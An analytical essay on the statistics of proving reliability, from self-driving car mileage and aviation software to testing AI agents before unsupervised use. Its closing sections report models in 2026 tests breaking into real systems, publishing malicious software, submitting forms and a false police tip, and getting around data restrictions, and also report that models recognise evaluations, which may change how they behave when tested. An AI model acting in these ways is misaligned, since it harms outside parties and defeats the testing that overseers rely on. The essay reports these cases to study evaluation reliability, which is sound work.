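By the success-run formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record showed only that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, or about 200 times the human rate.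 Human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of driving as far without a fatal crash.

A car would fail the 275-million-mile test after a single death, even if it were safer than human drivers. A car with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would pass only 9% of the time, and one ten times as safe as human drivers would pass 74% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20% if some people died. The standard deviation of a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x, which falls to 20% when x = 96. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for 96 deaths to occur, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

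Showing that the cars are safer than people takes longer still. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the cars' true rate. The distance needed is

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on the test's power, which is the chance that a safer car will pass. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the formula gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the cars about 99, and the test must be long enough to distinguish that difference from luck. A test of 5 billion miles would have only 50% power. If the cars are 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles.

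Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they require much less driving.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

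A low injury rate is some evidence of a low death rate, but a car that avoids most minor collisions could still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed.

The human benchmark also changes over time. US drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure, and much of the improvement came from better vehicles. One study that Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exact, so their test distances are probably too short.

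Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, because it depends on a fleet of 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND report asks what could justify putting so many cars on the road to begin with. That seems right. A large fleet can reveal whether a car is safe, but only by exposing the public to the risk that the test was meant to rule out. (Robotaxis have since driven far more miles than RAND's imaginary fleet could have.)

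### An agent that could destroy data

The same method works for AI agents if the tester counts tasks instead of miles. Suppose a company will let an agent manage its databases unsupervised only if the agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, the agent would need to complete 300,000 tasks without destroying data to show that it meets this limit.

If the tester is willing to accept a few failures, the test has to be longer. An agent exactly at the limit would fail μ = nF times on average in n tasks, and its chance of failing r times or fewer is

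e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^r/r!)

The tester chooses n to make this 5%. μ is then about 3.00 for r = 0, as before, 4.74 for r = 1, and 6.30 for r = 2. *Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures* (Kensler, 2014) gives an equivalent formula for planning tests of military equipment.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1 million |
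|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |

An agent ten times better than the company requires would still fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time. Kensler describes a similar problem with a popular rule for military tests. Suppose a drone must average at least 100 hours between failures. The rule allows one failure in 300 hours, which gives 80% confidence that a drone that passes meets the requirement. A drone that averages 200 hours would pass only 56% of the time, and a drone would need to average about 364 hours to pass 80% of the time. A short test can therefore cost more than it saves, because the manufacturer has to build a much better drone to be reasonably sure it passes. With a 908-hour test that allows six failures, the 200-hour drone would pass 83% of the time.

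Before starting, the tester should decide how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 300,000 tasks, see one failure, extend the test to 474,000, see another, and extend it to 630,000. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then gets three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9%. A company under pressure to release an agent would be tempted to keep extending the test until the agent passed.

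### When tasks resemble one another

These numbers all hold only if the tasks are independent, but many test tasks are slight variations of one another. A tester might write 3,000 scenarios and make 100 versions of each by changing the names, dates and wording. An agent that handles one version safely will probably handle most of the others safely too, so the hundredth version adds much less evidence than the first.

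Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it by dividing the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 300,000 tasks are worth only about 27,500 independent ones. If the agent passes them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 in 9,200, not 1 in 100,000. The tester would need almost 3.3 million tasks of this kind to show the lower rate. (The correction is approximate for failures this rare.)

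For a rare failure, a correlation of 0.1 means that when the agent destroys data in one version of a scenario, it has about a 10% chance of doing so in each of the other 99. Each failure would therefore come with about ten others in the same scenario, on average. The same number of failures would fall in fewer scenarios, and a test could more easily miss all of those scenarios. Writing more scenarios is therefore better than making more versions of each. At the same correlation, ten versions of each of 30,000 scenarios would be worth about 158,000 independent tasks.

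Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) mentions cars that make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change, and software that keeps failing because an early error has corrupted its internal state. An agent that carries a false assumption from one task to the next could also fail repeatedly. Salako and Zhao developed a way for testers to include doubts about independence in their calculations. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless but can make a tester much too confident.

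They also found that a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. One likely reason is that strongly correlated tests tend to produce perfect records even when the system is unreliable, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence that the tests were not all checking the same thing.

### Limits from aviation

Engineers encountered these limits decades before anyone tested AI agents. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures in airliner systems to occur less than once in a billion hours, and one safety processor for urban trains had a target of once in a trillion hours. In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that complex software met such targets.

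Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free run reveals about the future. Suppose a system has an unknown but constant failure rate of λ per hour, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing. A tester who knows nothing else might begin by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. The clean run makes high values less plausible, in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted t₀ hours. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

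chance of lasting another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so however long the system has run without failing, the tester can give only even odds that it will run as long again. To give even odds of another billion hours without a failure, the tester would first need to watch the system run for a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

The same formula works for tasks. After 300,000 clean tasks, the agent has an even chance of completing another 300,000 cleanly. If the company runs 1,000 copies that each do 100 tasks a day, that is only three days of work. For a 95% chance of a full year without destroying any data, the company would need a clean test of about 690 million tasks.

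Even odds of a second clean run are consistent with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the agent has only a 5% chance of a second clean run, and if the rate is 1 in 10 million, it has a 97% chance. The tester doesn't know the true rate, and the average chance over all the possible rates is one half.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is "rather unrealistic", since testers usually know something about how engineers built a system. But when the test is short compared with the target, the tester's final confidence comes almost entirely from that prior knowledge. In one of their examples, a tester can run a system for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. The tester must already believe before the test that the chance is 46%.

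In the other paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

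Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't reduce the testing time needed by enough, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system in which removing faults raised the average time between failures 3.6-fold, but total testing time had to rise almost 12-fold to achieve this. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

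Testing the parts of a system separately avoids the long test only if the tester can assume that the parts fail independently. Suppose an agent tries to destroy data in 1 in 1,000 tasks, and a separate checker misses 1 in 1,000 of those attempts. If the failures are independent, the whole system destroys data in one task in a million, and about 3,000 trials of each part would be enough to show it. But a situation that confuses the agent may well confuse the checker too. To find out whether it does, the tester needs to see the checker catch about 3,000 of the agent's real attempts, which would take about 3 million tasks to collect, as many as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about redundant software, because experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

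### Evidence from before the test

Developers normally have some reason to think a system is safe before they test it in use. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, showed how such evidence could reduce the distance that RAND calculated. (Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, was one of them.)

Using prior evidence in a full statistical analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers. Zhao and colleagues ask the tester for only a few. For example, the tester might be 90% confident that a car meets an engineering goal of being 100 times as safe as human drivers. Their method then finds the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits this statement. If the test produces no deaths, that set assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the car is only just more dangerous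 than human drivers, because that is the hardest danger to detect.

Let θ be the tester's confidence that the system meets the goal, ε the failure rate at the goal, and p the rate that the test must rule out. For a final confidence of C, the number of clean trials is approximately

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

The table applies this to cars that must be at least as safe as human drivers, and to the agent that must keep its rate of destroying data below 1 in 100,000 tasks. In both cases, the engineering goal is 100 times stricter than the requirement, and C is 95%.

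| Confidence before the test that the system meets its goal | Miles without a death | Tasks without destroying data |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 75,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 297,000 |
| 10% | 476 million | 519,000 |

Strong prior evidence that failures are rare cuts the test to a quarter of its length, while a sceptical tester needs more trials than the success-run formula gives. A tester who starts with even odds needs almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated.

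The saving depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong, because engineers can check simple software much more thoroughly than a neural network. A developer's past record is harder to use. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the tester knows nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight earlier agents that had all met the goal of 1 failure in 10 million tasks. Showing that even one of them had met it would take about 30 million tasks without a failure.

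A strong prior belief can also make the test longer if something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues considered cars that had killed 43 people, and asked how far they must have driven to show a death rate 20% below the human one. Standard statistics gives about 5 billion miles, but their method gives 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The method uses the most pessimistic reading of that confidence, which in this case is that the cars were expected to be almost perfect, and 43 deaths make that very hard to believe.

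The same thing happens to the agent. If the best conceivable agent would destroy data once in 10 billion tasks, a single failure raises the requirement from 75,000 tasks to about 1.2 million, whereas the standard method would then require only 474,000. The figure of 10 billion is close to a guess, and a different guess would change the answer, so this method is much more useful for records with no failures than for records with some.

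### What happens after an update

Failure counts describe one version of a system, and developers keep changing their systems. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) points out that a car's earlier record could be invalidated by changes in where it drives or by any software update, which may come weekly. The equivalents for an agent include a new model, new instructions, and access to a new tool.

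Even an update that fixes a known fault can make a system worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials should restart at zero after each update.

That is often too pessimistic, because most updates leave much of a system unchanged. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, suggests giving earlier data half weight if it may not fully apply. The agent's 300,000 clean tasks would then count as 150,000, and the new version would need about 150,000 more to bring the total back to 300,000. Each later update would require the same number if the developer again halved the weight of all earlier data. But half is an arbitrary weight, which may be too low after fixing a typo in the instructions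 and much too high after training a new model.

Zhao and colleagues base the discount on how confident the tester is that the new version is no worse than the old one. They start with a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show human-level safety with 90% prior confidence. The agent figures below come from applying their formula to a version that has completed about 75,000 tasks without a failure.

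| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 21,000 |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 190,000 |

If the tester is only 80% confident that the new version is at least as good as the old one, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, despite the old one's clean record. This is because the tester began with 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal. If the tester also has direct reasons to think the new version meets the goal, starting again from those reasons could be quicker.

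More testing of the old version doesn't always help either. An extremely long record without failures suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, but there is still a 20% chance that the new one is worse, and the record sets no limit on how much worse it could be.

### Why agents are cheaper to test

An agent can restart its count much more easily than a car can. If each task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish 300,000 tasks in 50 hours. At $5 per task, the running cost in the earlier break-even example, the test would cost $1.5 million. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years for its 275 million miles, and a failure could kill someone. When an agent destroys a copy of a database, the tester can simply restore it. (Whether such tests resemble real use closely enough is a separate problem.)

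Butler and Finelli recognized in 1993 that some systems would be much easier to test than aircraft. A flight computer responds to its sensors ten or more times a second, so it must respond correctly hundreds of thousands of times in a ten-hour flight. A system that acts only once a month makes far fewer decisions, and if testers could run each one in a tenth of a second, the 1.1-million-year test would take 16 days.

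They warned that slower systems usually take longer to test, and that each answer has to be checked. A program can check for destroyed data by comparing the database before and after each task. Other failures need human judgment. If an expert spent ten minutes looking for dangerous errors in each of 300,000 pieces of legal advice, the checking would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

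The cost of testing also rises tenfold with each additional nine of reliability. At $5 per task, showing that an agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks would cost $150 million, and the developer might have to pay for the tests again with the next version.

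## What did self-driving cars show about proving reliability?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show they were as safe as human drivers. But Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 without waiting for that proof. Its cars drove only 74,000 driverless miles there that year.

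### What the mileage can settle

Waymo's regularly updated web page, *Safety Impact*, compares the company's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, regardless of fault. The published percentages imply the counts below. The confidence intervals treat the human crash rates as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
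|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo confirms serious injuries using police reports, which it can't always get in time, so it may have missed a few. Even if the real count were six, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo needed far less driving than RAND's 161 million miles to show that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. RAND's figure was for cars only 20% better than people, and a larger difference takes fewer miles to detect. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, through October 2023, and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Over that distance, the rates amount to about three crashes for Waymo and 20 for human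 drivers. Conclusions about more serious crashes needed more driving. Kusano (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, drew the first statistical conclusions about them after 56.7 million miles.

Those studies came from Waymo, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people fail to report about half of their crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 159, including the doubtful cases. Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of such crashes was 68% below that of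 human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

That sample was too small to show how Waymo compared with human drivers in the rarer kinds of crash. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval ran from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Over its longer record, Waymo has now had nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

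It is even harder to show a difference in deaths. Waymo doesn't report them separately, because it has not driven far enough in its areas to detect a significant difference. Teoh and colleagues' figures suggest that it is getting close. Human drivers in their study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (RAND's figure of 1.09 counts deaths, whereas this one counts a fatal crash between two cars once for each driver.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo could conclude with 95% confidence that its rate was lower only if it had been in no more than one.

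All these totals combine many versions of Waymo's software, so they don't show that the current version is safe. But Waymo now drives enough to test each version separately for most kinds of harm. When it reached 170 million miles, it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. By the rule of three, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it was no worse than human drivers, which would take less than four weeks. For fatal crashes, it would need to drive about 136 million miles without one, which would take about eight months. The public would be exposed to the new version during either test.

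### Is the comparison fair?

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's figures show 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have, while Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes and 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Waymo assumes that the city's human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues assume 1.27.

Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because it adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the busy streets where Waymo's cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues use only reported crashes, from a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that Teoh and colleagues' weaker San Francisco result may simply reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report.

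The choice of human benchmark affects how large Waymo's advantage is more than whether it has one. Across all its cities, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49, without correcting for unreported crashes. This comparison favors human drivers, but Waymo's rate is still 55% lower.

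Both comparisons also include drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. Teoh and colleagues defend this benchmark as a measure of how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a car "safe". Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for that driving. There is also not enough public data to compare robotaxis with taxi drivers.

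*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which insurance claims for injuries were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and, in a stricter comparison, 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars. Better vehicles therefore explain little of the difference. Empty cars explain some of it, since almost half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. But airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo car is carrying anyone, and Waymo has reduced crashes in which airbags deploy by about as much as it has reduced injury claims.

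These results don't show how the cars would perform in places where they don't drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' warning that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. Its cities get little snow, and its safety comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively few miles. Both studies also removed freeways from the human figures, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how the cars would handle heavy snow.

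Waymo's cars also have human help, since they can contact a remote worker for information or advice in confusing situations. In the interview that popularised the "march of nines", Karpathy suspected that people were more involved than passengers realised, and that companies had moved the driver out of sight. Waymo answers such criticism by citing an independent audit that found its cars to be autonomous by industry standards. The crash rate measures the cars and their helpers together, so it can't show how safe the cars would be alone. But the helpers answer questions rather than approve every turn, and the cars must still recognise danger and brake by themselves.

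Finally, outsiders depend on companies for mileage data. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes enough mileage for a full comparison. Anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations, but even the IIHS study relies on Waymo's own count of its miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company by comparing their types of crash instead of using mileage, so it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people.

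### How the cars got permission

California approved self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Companies that carry passengers also need permits from the Public Utilities Commission, which first allow free pilot rides and later paid ones. None of these permits required a company to prove statistically that its cars were as safe as human drivers.

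Testing with safety drivers could not have proved that self-driving cars were reliable without them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but that record reflects the safety drivers' skill as well as the cars'. Supervision can also fail, as it did in 2018 when an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

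Supervised driving did provide evidence about small collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes are common enough to reveal moderate or large differences after 6.1 million supervised miles. According to Waymo (2023), its first million driverless miles included only two collisions serious enough to report to the police. That was encouraging, but a million miles is far too short a distance to reveal much about deaths.

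In August 2023, the commission let Waymo and General Motors' Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. By the end of that year, Waymo had driven only about 10 million driverless miles, less than 4% of RAND's 275 million.

Starting small limited the harm that an unsafe car could do. If Waymo's cars in 2020 had been 100 times as deadly as human drivers, they would have killed 0.08 people on average over 74,000 miles. At 4 million miles a week, cars that dangerous would kill about four people a week. A small launch can therefore be reasonable without much proof, but the same evidence would not justify a large launch or an update that reaches a large fleet all at once.

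Regulators also relied on crash reports to catch problems after launch. California has required them from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required them nationally since 2021. These reports only work if companies are honest. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later reached a settlement with NHTSA over failing to report the crash fully.

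California suspended Cruise without needing to establish its death rate. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's crash record had also been a warning sign. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 that people would probably or possibly have reported, against 16 for Waymo.

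Federal crash reporting is still incomplete. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports, which should remove many trivial scrapes from the data. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising. Federal investigators also continue to examine individual crashes, and in 2026 they opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

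### Did forecasters get driving wrong?

Karpathy took an apparently perfect Waymo ride in about 2014, six years before the public could use the service in Phoenix and eight before it reached San Francisco. Anyone who treated that ride as the arrival of self-driving cars would have been years too early, though how many years depends on what counts as arrival.

| Threshold | When cars met it |
|---|---|
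| One apparently perfect ride | About 2014 |
| Driverless service for the public in one city | 2020 |
| Evidence of fewer injuries than human drivers | 2023 |
| Service in ten large US cities | About 2026 |
| Evidence of fewer deaths than human drivers | Not yet |
| Driving anywhere a person can, in any conditions | Not yet |

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 60% chance that people in ten US cities would be able to hail a self-driving car by July 2023, and he made about a dozen bets on it at even odds. He lost them because Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified by the deadline. He then estimated that ten of the 50 largest cities would have a service in about two and a half years. Almost three years later, Waymo listed 11, though he thought a few still had waiting lists. The milestone therefore took about ten years instead of the roughly seven he had expected.

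Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough to use is much larger than benchmark scores suggest. But he did not think his original forecast had been absurd. In hindsight, he would have given the bet a 30–40% chance, and he considered 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. He also disputed the popular story that experts had been wildly optimistic. He said most of the technical people he spoke to in 2016 thought even odds were too generous, and that deployment was faster than most of them expected.

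Christiano was also reluctant to apply the lesson to all AI, because driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most minutes are easy, and the main task is to avoid a disaster in the few that aren't. A software engineer can write tests and reconsider a decision before acting on it. In the same account, Christiano put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at about 30% and said self-driving cars had made him somewhat more cautious.

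Yarrow Bouchard was more pessimistic, arguing in late 2025 that self-driving was not close to solved. Uber, Lyft, Apple and General Motors had all given up or sold their projects. Waymo had only about 2,000 commercial cars, although it had made deals in 2018 for up to 82,000. Bouchard reasoned that there would be many more if the technology worked. The cars also relied on remote helpers, detailed maps and carefully chosen streets, and Waymo's own engineers still described rare situations as an unsolved problem.

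Bouchard has also used driving to argue against early AGI. Driving seems much narrower than general intelligence, so it would be surprising if AGI arrived before a car that could drive anywhere a person can. Christiano answers that driving may not be easier. Evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so a task that feels simple to them could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. Cars also must run their software on a small onboard computer, while an AI agent can use a data centre.

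Waymo's growth since then has weakened the argument based on its small fleet. Its total driverless distance rose from 170.7 million miles in December 2025 to 220 million in March 2026 and 271.3 million in June. In those six months, it drove twice as far as in all the years through 2024. Its injury rate stayed low as it expanded, and its rate of serious injuries is about one nineteenth of the human rate, or 1.3 nines better. This is strong evidence that a system that uses machine learning can be very reliable, at least on familiar streets and with remote help.

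Bouchard is still right that nobody has built a car that can drive everywhere, and many well-funded companies failed to build even a limited service. For AI forecasting, this history supports expecting a long delay between a good demonstration and dependable use, but not the claim that the last few nines of reliability are out of reach. Six years passed between Karpathy's ride and a limited public service, but agents could take much less time or much more, because we can't infer one technology's delay from another's.

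### Why agents may be different

A robotaxi does one job on streets that change slowly, and failures per mile is a reasonable measure of its reliability. An AI agent might edit a spreadsheet, negotiate with a supplier and delete old files in one morning, so a clean record at one of these tasks may be weak evidence of reliability at the others. An employer could restrict an agent to one kind of task, much as Waymo restricts its cars to certain streets, but the agent's record would then be evidence only of how reliably it does that kind of task, not of how reliably it would do general work.

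Researchers can also use decades of police reports to estimate how often human drivers crash. Even so, two careful studies used rates for San Francisco that differed by a factor of five. Most office work has no comparable records. Nobody publishes how often database administrators accidentally destroy data per 100,000 tasks, so a company that wanted an agent to be as reliable as a person would first have to measure how often people make such mistakes.

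A self-driving car can kill someone within a second, whereas many of an agent's mistakes can be undone. An agent can also often stop and wait for an answer, while a car that does so may block traffic. This should make it possible to use agents in some jobs long before they are as reliable as robotaxis. But a single software mistake can affect far more people than a car crash, as in Karpathy's example of leaked personal data.

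The need to build cars also slowed the spread of robotaxis, so Waymo ran a small fleet for years before it had a large one. A software company can release an agent to every customer on the same day, which leaves no time to find its faults in a small release first.

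## What evidence besides counting failures could justify unsupervised use?

People can get a driving licence after a written exam and about an hour on the road, which is far too little driving to show that they rarely crash. Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that this short test is enough because examiners already know a lot about people, who are predictable enough that an hour's driving indicates how they will drive elsewhere. A self-driving car could pass the same exam without earning the same trust. Gavran thinks AI programmers also need much more testing than human ones, because the AI's mistakes can be stranger.

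A company that wants to use an agent unsupervised therefore has to rely more on tests. But a count of test tasks completed without failure is good evidence only if the tasks resemble real ones, the agent behaves as it would in real use, and the testers notice its failures. Several events in 2026 showed how easily these conditions can fail.

### Unfamiliar conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Nothing in Anthropic's audits before release had indicated misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested a model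 on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

These failures were rare across all the tests but common under the conditions that produced them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which involved six test runs, or roughly one run in 23,500. When Anthropic later recreated similar conditions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

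A good test result can therefore be worthless if real work has a different mix of situations than the test. Suppose an agent fails 80% of the time in one unusual situation and never fails otherwise. If that situation makes up 1 in 100,000 test tasks, the agent fails once in 125,000 tasks, which would satisfy the company that wanted its database agent to fail less than once in 100,000. If the same situation makes up 1 in 1,000 real tasks, the agent will fail once in 1,250, or 80 times as often as the company allows.

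The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident after deliberately giving models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI considers the incident serious, although its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In all these tests, the models were asked to carry out cyberattacks and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.

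Milder failures have happened in less unusual work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around restrictions on data, with minimal impact. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

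The false tip also shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. Claude submitted it on 18 July, but the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). If testers notice only a quarter of an agent's failures, 300,000 apparently clean tasks show that its failure rate is below 1 in 25,000, rather than below 1 in 100,000.

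### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave better in a test because it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in UK AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in December 2026. The model may have considered this without believing it, and a model that believes it is being tested may still behave normally. But if considering the possibility did change its behaviour, only the other 4% of runs would show how it acts when it suspects nothing. A test of 300,000 tasks would then contain 12,000 useful ones, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 4,000.

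Nobody has published a good estimate of how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. It found such an influence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a company needs that information to decide whether to trust the audit.

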